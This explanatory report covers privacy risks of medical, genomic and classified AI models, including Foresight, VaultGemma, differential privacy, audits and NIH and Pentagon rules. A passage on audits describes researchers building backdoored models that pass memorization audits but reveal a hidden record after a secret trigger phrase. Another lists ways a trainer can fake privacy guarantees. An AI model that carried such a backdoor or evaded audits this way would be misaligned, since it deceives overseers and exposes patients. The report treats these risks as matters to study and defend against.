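Later work has focused on making the checks practical for staff who are not machine-learning experts. The RELEASE-AI framework, described in the poster *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), sorts models into a few groups by the kind of output they produce. Staff and researchers agree on a model's group, which determines the checks. If a model stores records, the researchers must either anonymize the training data or let only trusted users query the model through a controlled system. For other groups, staff can estimate the risk only by simulating attacks.

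*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full framework, which follows a project from its design to the release of the model. The framework has 28 statements, each assigned to a role, such as the researcher or the TRE's operator, and marked as something that person must, should or could do. It also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. A model of waiting times that stays within one hospital group would need less checking than a public model trained on records from an HIV clinic.

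That is a sensible way to use limited staff time, but the likelihood of an attack can change after release. If someone posts the waiting-time model online, people the staff never considered can attack it.

TREs have reached different conclusions about whether such checks are enough. Dementias Platform UK's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* reports that data owners in its workshops considered simulated attacks adequate assurance for release. The platform nevertheless decided that researchers should need to take models out as rarely as possible. UK LLC, a TRE for long-running studies of volunteers, is stricter. Under its policy as of December 2025, researchers may ask to bring AI models in but cannot take any out. (A US rule on models trained on genomic data is similarly restrictive.)

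### Foresight, a model meant to stay inside

The largest British test of these questions so far is Foresight, which works like a language model but predicts the next event in a patient's medical history instead of the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers from two London universities trained it inside NHS England's secure environment. The training data contained no direct identifiers. It covered more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses, vaccinations and hospital admissions, for about 57 million people between November 2018 and December 2023.

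The model's developers promised from the start to keep it in the secure environment. The NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research centre, announced in May that the model and the data would "remain under strict NHS control." NHS England says the trained model and the data stay in the secure environment at all times. AWS and Databricks provided computing power but had no access to the data, the model or its outputs. Ellershaw (2025), one of the researchers, adds in a set of slides titled *Foresight* that the model's predictions also stay inside.

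If anyone wanted to release Foresight, its small size would offer some protection. Ellershaw reports that it has 243 million weights. Morris and colleagues measured a storage capacity of 3.6 bits per weight in language models. At that rate, Foresight could store about 15 bits per person, roughly enough to identify one of the 40,000 kinds of event in the data, so it can't contain most people's histories. But on the same assumptions, it could hold about 300,000 complete histories without their dates, since an average history has about 175 events.

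NHS England says an advantage of national data is that the model can learn about rare diseases and minority groups. But a model is also most likely to memorize the records of patients with rare diseases. Checking these patients one at a time would mean retraining the model without each of them. Ellershaw says training took four days on eight graphics chips, so a hundred retrainings on the same equipment would take more than a year.

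The objection that stopped Foresight was about permission to use the data. The records included data that general practitioners (GPs) had supplied for Covid-19 research. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known NHS England was using this data to train an AI model. On 29 May 2025, their joint committee on information technology asked NHS England to refer itself to the ICO, the data protection regulator, and to pause the project in the meantime.

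Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the RCGP, said GPs wanted "to be sure data isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The researchers described Foresight as Covid research because they were testing how well it predicted the pandemic's direct and indirect effects, but the launch publicity also presented it as a tool for predicting heart attacks and planning health care in general. Keeping the model inside the secure environment could not settle this dispute, because the GPs objected to the training itself.

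By 5 June, NHS England had paused the project, and its data protection office was reviewing how the environment had shared the data, according to the minutes of NHS England's Advisory Group for Data. The ICO also looked into the matter. Its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests, shows that it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight.

Much of what is known about the project since then comes from *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile article by medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy. The article quotes a paper that the researchers published in August 2026. They had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and measured how well it predicted. When NHS England cut off their access, they had not yet asked to take even their summary results out through the output check.

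medConfidential describes Foresight as still paused after that paper appeared. It also says that a new government direction in 2026 allowed wider use of the GP data, which it regards as a broken promise. Future projects may therefore not face the same objection about Covid research, though GPs and patients could still object to training AI on their records.

### Releasing the weights or allowing only queries

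The main scientific argument for releasing a health model is that others can then test it on different patients. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) describes Delphi-2M, a similar model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases and that researchers also tested on a second country's population. A model trained only on English records might learn the habits of English hospitals, such as which codes they use for an illness, and work badly elsewhere.

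Testing on the original data can also repeat a mistake in that data. *Medical world models in healthcare* reports on a study in which records listed later diagnoses as if doctors had known them at admission. This made a model look much more accurate than it was, and its accuracy fell when it had only the information available at the time. NHS England says the Foresight team hopes to test its model in other nations. That would require sending the model abroad, bringing foreign records to it, or retraining it there.

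Clinical use makes access from outside more necessary. A doctor who wants a prediction during an appointment can't apply to enter a secure research environment and wait for staff to check the answer. The hospital needs either its own copy of the model or a connection to a service that runs it.

With a query service, the NHS could keep the weights, record who uses the model and switch it off if something goes wrong. An earlier paper, *Foresight* (2022), pointed readers to a web app. However, hospitals would depend on the service being available and would have to send it their patients' details. A hospital with its own copy of the model can keep those details on its own computers.

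A limit on queries would do little to protect a particular patient. The insurer in the kidney example needed only one answer from the clinic's model for membership inference on Varga, and its query would look exactly like one from her doctor. Restricting access to approved doctors would help more. The service could also report "high risk" instead of 96%, which would hide the small differences in confidence that the attack uses, but doctors would lose that detail too.

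medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers should do the safety testing inside the secure environment and take out only what they have learned, such as that the drug dexamethasone helps certain types of patients. Other researchers can check and challenge a statement like that, whereas a file of several gigabytes may contain patient data that nobody can find.

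This would work well if researchers use a model to discover which treatment helps which patients. It would not work for Foresight's main purpose, which is to estimate many risks for each patient from their whole medical history. The researchers could publish a list of the risk factors they found, but a doctor could not get the same predictions from it.

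## VaultGemma: what differential privacy guarantees and what it costs

A simulated attack tests a model only against attacks that TRE staff already know. Differential privacy changes the training itself to limit how much the model can reveal about any one training example, and that limit holds against any attack on the model, including ones not yet invented. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights trained with differential privacy from the start, and published how far it lags behind models trained without it.

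### The definition

A private training program makes random choices, so it could produce many different models from the same notes. Differential privacy limits how much Varga's note can shift their probabilities. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, give the standard definition. A program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set S of possible results. The symbols mean the following:

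- D and D′ are the two datasets, here the notes with and without Varga's. The rule must also hold with the two swapped.
- M(D) is the model that the program produces from D.
- S is any group of possible models, such as all those that complete "Ines Varga, 47," with her diagnosis.
- Pr is the probability, over the program's random choices, that the model falls in that group.
- e is the constant 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets how far apart the two probabilities may be. At ε = 0 and δ = 0 they must be equal, so the model could learn nothing from the data.
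- δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare results that break the limit.

At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so if we ignore δ, studying the model can change someone's odds that Varga's note was in the data by at most that factor. Someone who thought the chance was 50% could become at most 88% sure, and someone who started at 0.1% could get to at most about 0.7%.

The guarantee is looser than it may sound. The insurer that tested the porphyria clinic's model raised its estimate for Varga from 4% to 25%, which multiplied the odds by 8. If the researchers had trained that model at ε = 2, the guarantee would still have allowed a rise to about 24%.

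Cyffers (2025) stresses two further properties in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*. First, nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the data. The company could fine-tune the hospital's model for years without loosening the limit on Varga's note. Second, the privacy losses from several releases add up in a known way. Two models trained on the same notes, each at ε = 2, have a combined ε of at most 4, even against an attacker who compares them.

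### Clipping, noise and accounting

The usual method is called DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes ordinary training in five places:

1. The program picks each batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their total.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit C. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, so a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5. If C is 1, clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8).
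4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C, where σ is called the noise multiplier. The program then divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
5. It keeps an account of the privacy lost so far, and training stops when the budget is used up.

In the network with one weight, Varga's record produced a change of 8, which is her error of 4 multiplied by her 2 earlier admissions. With C = 1, clipping reduces this to 1. If three other patients contribute −0.5, 0.6 and −1, the total is 0.1. With a noise multiplier of 1, the program might draw noise of 0.4, which raises the total to 0.5. Dividing by the four patients and multiplying by the step size of 0.1 gives 0.0125, so the weight moves from 3 to 3.0125.

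An observer can no longer work out Varga's stay from her update, because the update no longer contains the size of her error. The observer also can't be sure that she was included at all. Without her, noise of 1.4 would have produced the same total, and noise of 0.4 is only about two and a half times as likely as noise of 1.4.

Each update uses up some of the budget, but an attacker's uncertainty about which updates used Varga's note reduces the total. *DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) gives the rough rule that T updates use about q × √T × ε, where q is the chance that a record is in any one batch. If each batch is a random 1% of the data, 10,000 updates at ε = 0.5 each use only about 0.01 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 5,000 by simple addition.

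Large batches make the noise less harmful. The noise has to hide one record, so its size doesn't depend on how many others are in the batch. When the program divides the total by 500,000 records instead of 100, the noise in the average becomes 5,000 times smaller. The common pattern stays the same size, because most records push the weights the same way. (Larger batches also include each record more often, which uses up some of this gain.)

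Each VaultGemma batch had about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 530 million tokens in total. That is over 130 times as many tokens as Ai2 used per batch for FlexOlmo's public model. Google needed 2,048 chips and computed each update in 64 smaller rounds. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would without differential privacy.

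The hospital cannot follow this advice very far, because its whole collection of 200,000 notes is smaller than one of VaultGemma's batches.

### What Google's model gained and lost

The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) says that Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and science articles as its Gemma 2 models. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

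Researchers usually want δ to be far below one divided by the number of records, because a program could satisfy the definition while publishing each record outright with probability δ. VaultGemma's training data contains about 12.7 billion sequences, and its δ is roughly one divided by that number. This is probably not a serious weakness, since DP-SGD adds noise to every update and never publishes a record outright.

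Google also ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million passages from the training data. It found no exact matches and no near matches, defined as those with up to 10% of the text differing. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorized some passages. The test covered only a tiny part of the data, but the result is consistent with the guarantee.

The table compares VaultGemma with two ordinary models, one of about the same size and age and one from 2019. The scores are percentages.

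| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna estimated the gap at roughly five years of progress. They called VaultGemma the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the beginning. Nine months later, in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still cited it as proof that the method works at production scale. That talk was mainly about fine-tuning, which is what the hospital would do. Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, so the tuned model can still reveal anything the base model had already memorized.

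### Ten notes about one patient

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, which may be part of a long document or several short documents packed together. Google included some documents up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate under the guarantee.

Under a rule called group privacy, the limit for a secret that appears in k records is about kε, because removing all k records takes k steps and each step can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε. If Varga has ten notes in the data, each protected at ε = 2, the limit for all ten is 20, which allows a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. The guarantee would still hold if someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that her notes were in the data became 99.8% sure. The allowance δ also grows, from about one in nine billion to almost 1%, so for practical purposes the guarantee no longer protects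 her.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, worked out the exact limit on an attacker's advantage when records are repeated and δ is zero. For membership inference, the advantage is the share of training records identified correctly minus the share of other records flagged by mistake. At ε = 2, the limit is 0.76 for a record that appears once. For two copies, the kε rule gives 0.96, but the exact limit is 0.86. For ten copies, the exact limit is 0.99995, so the more careful calculation doesn't help Varga.

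The hospital could protect Varga better by treating each patient as one unit. The program would then combine the gradients from all ten of her notes before clipping, and ε = 2 would cover the notes together. Sinha and McKenna say this is the better choice when it is clear which data belongs to whom. But treating each patient as one unit leaves fewer units to average over, so the noise does more harm. It also doesn't cover what other patients' notes say about Varga, such as a family history in her sister's file.

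Whatever unit the hospital chooses, the model can still learn the link between hemin and porphyria from other patients' notes. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma essentially does not know a fact that occurred in just one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurred in many. The method is designed to let the model learn common patterns, so a drug company's secret findings, or dangerous knowledge in a laboratory's data, could get out with the model.

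Cyffers adds that differential privacy can't help when a model's purpose is to reveal private information. If a company trains a model to predict which people have a mental illness, an accurate model exposes them whatever ε its developers report.

### From the guarantee to actual extraction

Che and colleagues also used ε to bound the chance that an attacker extracts a secret. They let the attacker send any number of queries and then submit a short list of guesses. The attacker's chance of success is at most e^ε × κ + δ, where κ is the chance of guessing right without the record.

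If Varga's phone number has seven unknown digits, κ is one in ten million for a single guess. Training at ε = 2 keeps the attacker's chance below about one in a million. But an acquaintance who knows her symptoms may have narrowed her illness to three equally likely diseases, so κ is one in three. The formula then gives a limit above 100%, and a second formula, better suited to easily guessed secrets, gives 91%. Che and colleagues show that some private programs leak as much as these limits allow. To keep the chance of extraction below 1% at ε = 2, a secret needs at least 739 equally likely values.

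Repetition weakens this protection too. With ten copies of the phone number in the data, the formula no longer gives any useful limit.

The number might still be safe in practice. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts and varied how often each appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of the 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, it needed to see a fact 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those it saw 900 times in total. The model and the experiment were small, but the results show that private training can keep a model from learning a secret even when the guarantee no longer covers it.

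### More invented facts

The same noise makes models less reliable. Ramesh and colleagues had VaultGemma and several other models write encyclopedia articles, then used an automatic checker to measure what share of the claims Wikipedia supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was trained before any of those Wikipedia articles existed.

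The private models tended to make up what they had failed to learn instead of leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise flattens a model's predictions. Where an ordinary model gives most of the probability to "hemin," a private one may spread it over several drugs and sometimes write the wrong one. In a discharge note, that error could harm a patient.

Fine-tuning had a similar but smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with six billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On 124 of these, about recent AI products, the model scored 37.7% with ordinary training, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 taught it nothing measurable about them, but it did not noticeably damage what the model already knew. The hospital's model would probably keep its general medical knowledge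 but learn little from rare cases.

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that differential privacy lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning on student essays and clinical cases. It proposes instead that the developer split the data in half and train a reference model on one half. While training the real model on the other half, the program penalizes it whenever it predicts a word much more confidently than the reference model does. The penalty therefore applies to a detail found only in Varga's note but not to a pattern that appears in both halves.

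In the researchers' tests, this method brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with little downside. But they have an interest in promoting their method, and it doesn't provide a limit on leakage that holds against every attack.

Others are more optimistic about private fine-tuning. NWQuantum's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data*, an article about work at Amazon, says that the US standards agency NIST sees good results when developers start from a large public model. In the article's own experiment, a small network that reads handwritten letters was 90% accurate without differential privacy, 82% at ε = 3 and 78% at ε = 1.5. How much performance the hospital would lose probably depends on how much of the drafting task the base model could already do.

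### The dispute over large values of ε

According to NWQuantum, NIST's guidance suggests that ε below 1 generally keeps the risk low, but many organizations use values between 1 and 10. At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so an attacker who starts with even odds could become almost certain, and many people consider such a guarantee meaningless.

Apple faced this criticism over its first use of differential privacy. Cyffers reports that Apple allowed a budget of 16 per person per day while advertising 1. At 16, the factor is about nine million, and each new day adds to the budget. Cyffers calls advertising such weak protection "privacy-washing."

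Yet Cyffers also argues that moderately large values of ε can still protect people. In one survey method, people flip coins before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question, so that each answer has a 75% chance of being true. This corresponds to ε = 1.1, and people have trusted the method since 1965. If the question is which of 3,790 emojis someone uses most, answers with the same 75% chance of being true correspond to ε = 9.3. In both cases, respondents can plausibly say that their recorded answer was random.

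A weakness of the comparison is that an observer learns far more from the emoji survey. Someone with no prior knowledge goes from 50% to 75% sure of an answer in the yes-or-no survey, but from one in 3,790 to 75% in the emoji survey.

Whether a large ε is good enough depends largely on the secret. By Che and colleagues' formula, even ε = 10 keeps the chance of extracting a random ten-digit patient number that appears in one record at about two in a million. But the same ε puts almost no limit on membership inference. An owner worried about leaked identifiers could reasonably accept an ε that the addiction clinic should reject.

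The value of ε also means little unless you know what the observer can see. In federated learning, noise that gives ε = 8 against a server that sees each participant's update can give about 0.08 against someone who sees only the combined result of 10,000 participants. The algorithm is the same, but the second figure assumes that everyone can trust the server. Cyffers therefore thinks that owners should pay more attention to what a guarantee covers than to the exact value of ε.

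An owner who avoids differential privacy because ε is hard to choose is left with methods that have been tested only against known attacks. But even a large ε can make a model much less accurate. Cyffers cites an image classifier trained at ε = 8 that scored 39.2% on a standard test, compared with about 90% for the best ordinary models.

### What an audit can find

An outsider may want to check whether a model meets the ε its developer claims. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual audit. The auditor flips a coin for each test record to decide whether it goes into the training data, and after training tries to tell which records went in. If the guesses are more accurate than ε = 2 would allow, the developer's claim of ε = 2 is false.

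An audit can only show that ε is at least a certain value. Poor guesses may only mean that the auditor used a weak attack. The auditor also has to influence the training, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial model.

Auditing a finished model is possible but can mislead. Cebere and colleagues describe an auditor who uses books from before 2020 as training records and books from after 2023 as the comparison. The auditor could tell the two groups apart by their vocabulary, even if the model had learned nothing from any book, and would wrongly accuse the developer. Their proposed corrections for such differences worked in tests on small image and text models. A TRE that withholds records from training at random, as DARE UK recommends, avoids the problem.

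Che and colleagues found a more serious weakness in audits. Many audits measure how confidently a model predicts a record when given that record's own text. Someone who controls the training can build a model that looks normal when tested this way on Varga's note but outputs the whole note after a secret trigger phrase. Che and colleagues did something similar with models of over a billion weights. They recovered the hidden text word for word with a single prompt, even though the models passed widely used audits.

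The opposite mistake can also happen. Che and colleagues constructed models that these audits would flag for memorization, although nobody could extract the secret from them. An auditor who relies on one kind of test can be wrong in either direction.

### The guarantee covers only the program that ran

If the software company writes the training program, it can claim ε = 2 but deliver weaker privacy. Ge and colleagues list ways to cheat: skipping the clipping, adding less noise, reusing noise, taking larger batches than declared, or protecting only some of the updates. Even an honest company has a reason to be tempted, since less noise makes a better model. Mistakes can also weaken privacy. Ge and colleagues cite a study that found part of Apple's system running with differential privacy switched off.

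The hospital therefore has to control the training code or be able to verify what the code did. If it can do either, the limit protects against tampered base models like those of Feng and Tramèr as well as accidental memorization, because it holds for any starting weights.

Google now lets outsiders check the code that trains models for its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that each phone encrypts its data before uploading it and attaches a list of the programs allowed to use it. Google publishes these programs in a public log, so anyone can read the code and check that it clips the data and adds noise. A key service running in secure hardware gives the decryption key only to a program on the list. The system also stops an operator from rerunning a finished round to get fresh noise, because comparing several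 noisy versions of the same result would reveal more about the data.

A company that wants to keep its method secret might still be able to use such a system. Daly and colleagues allow a secret step if it processes each user's data separately and the public program then applies the privacy protection. In the hospital's case, the company could hide how it prepares each patient's notes but would have to publish the part that combines them. Everyone would also have to trust the secure hardware, which Daly and colleagues say has known limitations.

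Another approach is to give evidence that the training followed the rules. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes Confidential-DPproof, a system that gives an auditor cryptographic proof that the training was private without revealing the data or the model. Ge and colleagues say that such proofs can make training more than a thousand times slower, even for a model with only ten million weights. In their tests, training a language model entirely inside a secure processor took eight to nine times as long as usual.

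Their own method added only 4% to 15%. Ordinary graphics chips do the heavy calculations, while a secure processor adds the noise and rechecks a random sample of the work. If it rechecked one update in twenty, for example, a trainer who cheated on 100 updates would have a 0.6% chance of going undetected. A trainer who cheats on only a few updates may go undetected, but in their tests, cheating on fewer than 50 brought little or no benefit. They don't claim to have tried every possible attack.

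Sanjaya and colleagues consider a situation closer to the hospital's, where the data owner runs a program it doesn't trust on its own machines. They designed a chip component that clips the gradients and adds the noise itself, then marks the result as safe. The program can process the notes in any way, but only marked results may leave. Even if the program hid Varga's note in a gradient, the component would clip the gradient and cover the note with noise, so the company could keep all its code secret. In simulations, the component slowed training by less than 0.3%, but the hospital would need chips that contain it.

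With today's equipment, the hospital's simplest choice is to do the training itself with an open-source library, such as the one Google used for VaultGemma.

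## The NIH and Pentagon cases: keeping the trained model inside as well

UK LLC bans taking AI models out of its secure environment. In March 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, introduced a similar rule restricting who may hold generative models trained on human genomes. A year later, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to train models on classified data inside secure facilities.

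### Weights that count as genomic data

NIH stores genomes from many studies in controlled-access repositories. To use them, researchers must apply, name the people who will work with the data, and promise not to pass it to anyone else. The promise also covers "data derivatives," things made from the data, such as a dataset in which a program has filled in missing parts of people's genomes.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) adds generative AI models, including their weights, to these derivatives. An approved team can still train such a model, but may share the weights only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep them after the project closes. A team that needs more time can ask NIH to renew the project.

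Suppose Varga gives her genome to a porphyria study, which puts it in a repository with 999 others. A university team uses them to train a model that generates realistic genomes. The team could give the model to an approved collaborator at another university, but not to the software company, and it would have to delete the model when the project ends.

NIH applies the same rules to every generative model trained on the data, so it avoids the work British staff do to estimate what a model's weights contain before release. A team that trains with differential privacy gets no extra freedom under these rules, however small its ε.

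The notice is somewhat inconsistent. In one paragraph, NIH says that training a generative model on the data may disclose it and "thus, violates" the agreement, but in another it lets approved teams continue. The notice also doesn't address models that only sort or score patients, such as the porphyria clinic's kidney model. If such a model's file stores complete records, the older ban on sharing the data would presumably cover it.

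The rule depends on researchers obeying it, since a team that has the weights can copy them. NIH can cut off access for a team that breaks its terms. In a December 2025 draft policy, NIH (2025) cites a Government Accountability Office recommendation that the agency actively monitor whether researchers follow its security rules for genomic data.

### Whether a genome model exposes its participants

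NIH explained its reasons two months after the notice, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). It said generative models may memorize and leak their training data. Judging by their titles, the five publications it listed as examples are about language models or medical AI in general, not models that generate genomes.

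Oprisanu, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2022) provide more direct evidence in *On Utility and Privacy in Synthetic Genomic Data*. They tested six ways of generating artificial genomes, and none gave both useful genomes and strong privacy in every case. Even when the artificial genomes closely resembled the real ones overall, membership inference often still worked on some people in the training data.

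Genomes are hard to disguise because they contain so much detail. Everyone inherits two copies of the genome, so at a place where two versions, A and G, are equally common, a quarter of people have AA, half have AG and a quarter have GG. The chance that two strangers have the same combination there is 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 0.375. For 30 such places that people inherit independently, the chance that they match at all of them is 0.375^30, or about one in six trillion. Thirty pairs of letters are therefore almost certainly enough to tell Varga apart from every unrelated person alive.

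Even averages can reveal who took part in a study. Suppose the porphyria study publishes only how common each version is among its 1,000 participants, at 100,000 independent places in the genome. Varga's genome pulls each of these figures slightly towards her own versions. At any one place, the pull is too small to distinguish from chance differences between groups. But the total pull grows in proportion to the number of places, while the total chance difference grows only with the square root of that number.

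Someone who has Varga's genome and knows the usual frequencies in the population could expect her total to stand out by about √(100,000 / 1,000) = 10 standard deviations, far too much for a coincidence. A model that generates realistic genomes has to learn much the same frequencies, so it may leak in a similar way. A leak could also affect Varga's relatives, who share much of her genome but never joined the study.

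NIH has faced this problem before. After researchers led by Nils Homer demonstrated an attack on such averages in 2008, NIH removed them from public view. Ten years later it made most of them public again, because it judged the risk low compared with their scientific value. The ban on sharing models could end the same way, but NIH would first need better evidence of how much the models leak.

### What happened to the temporary ban

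NIH describes the ban as a temporary pause. In the May 2025 request, it asked how serious leaks from generative models are, which privacy techniques might prevent them, and what else might help. It said it planned to explain how researchers could keep and share their models. According to NIH's *Comment Form*, the request closed on 16 July 2025. NIH does not appear to have issued guidance on keeping and sharing models since then, so the restrictions from March 2025 apparently still apply.

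The draft policy of December 2025 would require controlled access for eleven kinds of human data, including genomes, health records, individual results from clinical trials and images of the head. Researchers could share such data openly only if the participants had explicitly agreed and a review found very little risk, or if a law or treaty allowed it. NIH did not mention AI models in the draft, so it is unclear whether a model trained on brain scans, for example, would face the same ban as a genome model.

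NIH came closest to addressing the question in a proposal about imputation servers. A laboratory that has measured only some places in a person's genome can upload those measurements to such a server, which estimates the rest by comparing them with a reference collection of genomes. The laboratory receives the estimate but never sees the collection. The server NIH describes encrypts the results and deletes the data after seven days.

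NIH currently doesn't let researchers build such servers themselves, but it proposes to allow this if they guard against known attacks and a federal agency funds or operates the server. NIH may therefore let more outsiders get answers based on controlled genomes while still forbidding them to hold a generative model trained on those genomes.

NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 replies to the draft. Lucina Uddin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that poorer institutions can't easily meet the required security standard, which "effectively prevents data sharing." Susan Tapert, a professor of psychiatry in San Diego, argued that the standard was meant for government information that could affect national security and was excessive for research data without names.

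The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) was more concerned with AI and asked NIH to explicitly support "reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments." Results are harder to reproduce under the present rule because nobody can test a model after the team deletes it. Another approved team could run the same code on the same data, but training involves random choices, so the new model might behave differently from the one behind the published results.

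The rule also makes models harder to reuse. Once a model is deleted, a team studying a different disease can't build on it. A hospital would have trouble using a model for its patients, because NIH approves people for specific projects, not for routine care. If the repository kept the model, as AMIA's request might allow, other researchers could test it there, but it still wouldn't be available in doctors' offices.

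In April 2026, NIH extended its rules for developers, the people who build tools for its repositories, to more kinds of controlled data. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) bars developers from selling data derivatives and requires them to destroy the derivatives when the work ends. The terms do not mention AI models. If NIH counts models as derivatives here too, the software company could not turn a model trained on this data into a product.

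### Rules that depend on what the model reveals

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model, or get such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They look at how the developer chose the data and trained the model, and at the results of simulated attacks.

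If a model passes, data protection law no longer applies to the model itself. Unlike the NIH rule, this gives the developer a reason to reduce memorization. But regulators need evidence and expertise for every decision, and the result may depend on who has access to the model. The EDPB expects more thorough testing of a model that anyone can use than of one that only a company's employees can query.

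The US Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data, in force since April 2025, restricts the transfer of large sets of Americans' data to "countries of concern," such as China and Russia, and to people and companies linked to them. For human genomes, the rule applies to data on more than 100 people. NIH based most of the data types in its draft policy on this rule.

One of the Justice Department's examples is a chatbot that a US company has trained on Americans' health data. The chatbot can reproduce that data in its answers, although this is not its main purpose. The company may not sell access to buyers covered by the rule if it knew, or should have known, that they could get the data this way. This applies even though the weights never leave the company, because the answers can contain the records.

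### The Pentagon's plan

Intelligence reports contain secrets about people, such as the names of informants, and together they also contain knowledge that no single report does. AI models on the Pentagon's classified networks could already read such reports to answer a question, but were not trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarizes a plan to do so that MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026. A company such as OpenAI or xAI would provide a copy of its model, which would be trained on classified data in an accredited data centre. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the resulting models as separate versions for military use.

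The Pentagon would still own the data, and the company's employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon planned to test how well the models learned from unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

Such a model is fairly easy to keep away from the public. It can run on computers with no internet connection, and only people with clearances can query it. A foreign spy would have to steal the weights or recruit a user, and intelligence agencies have long experience guarding against both. But the theft of the weights would be more serious than the loss of a few documents, because one file might reveal the contents of many reports.

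The data could also leave through the company. The reports say that the Pentagon would own the data, but do not explain what the company could take back from the trained copy. If it used the copy's weights to improve its commercial model, secrets could reach the public. The Intercept (2026) found that four Pentagon contracts for AI prototypes provide for a two-way exchange of data and expertise. These terms don't mean that classified data would go to the companies, but a contract for classified training would need to state clearly that the weights stay inside.

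### Colleagues with different clearances

Intelligence agencies divide secrets by subject as well as by clearance level, and people see only what they need for their work. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, on what would happen if every analyst's AI assistant had learned all of an agency's secrets: "Compartmentalization goes out the window." An analyst who works on Iraq could ask for the real names of informants in Asia.

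The problem is real and hard to solve with the usual defences, though Raymond has a reason to stress the danger because he runs a company that sells an alternative. The Iraq analyst has a valid account, asks questions all day as part of the job, and may not be looking for other people's secrets. A question about who supplies weapons to a militia could lead the model to mention a shipment known only from an informant in China.

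The agency could train the model to refuse some questions, but Liu and colleagues showed with books that text can remain in the weights after a model has learned to refuse. Differential privacy would do little to protect an informant who appears in ten reports, as with Varga's ten notes, or a secret pattern that runs through many reports.

The agency could arrange access in several ways:

| Option | Who can use it | Main drawback |
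|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | Only people allowed to read all of its training data | Very few people qualify |
| One model with filters on its answers | Everyone | A reworded secret may get past the filter |
| A model for each clearance level | Everyone cleared for that level | It does not separate subjects within a level |
| A module for each subject | Each person uses the permitted modules | The agency must train and manage many modules |
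| A public model that looks up documents | Everyone, with a separate library for each job | The model does not learn from the documents |

A separate model for each classification level would fit how the Pentagon already divides its networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified* (2026) explains that one type of network handles information up to the secret level and another highly restricted data. The model for the secret level would train only on documents that everyone at that level may read.

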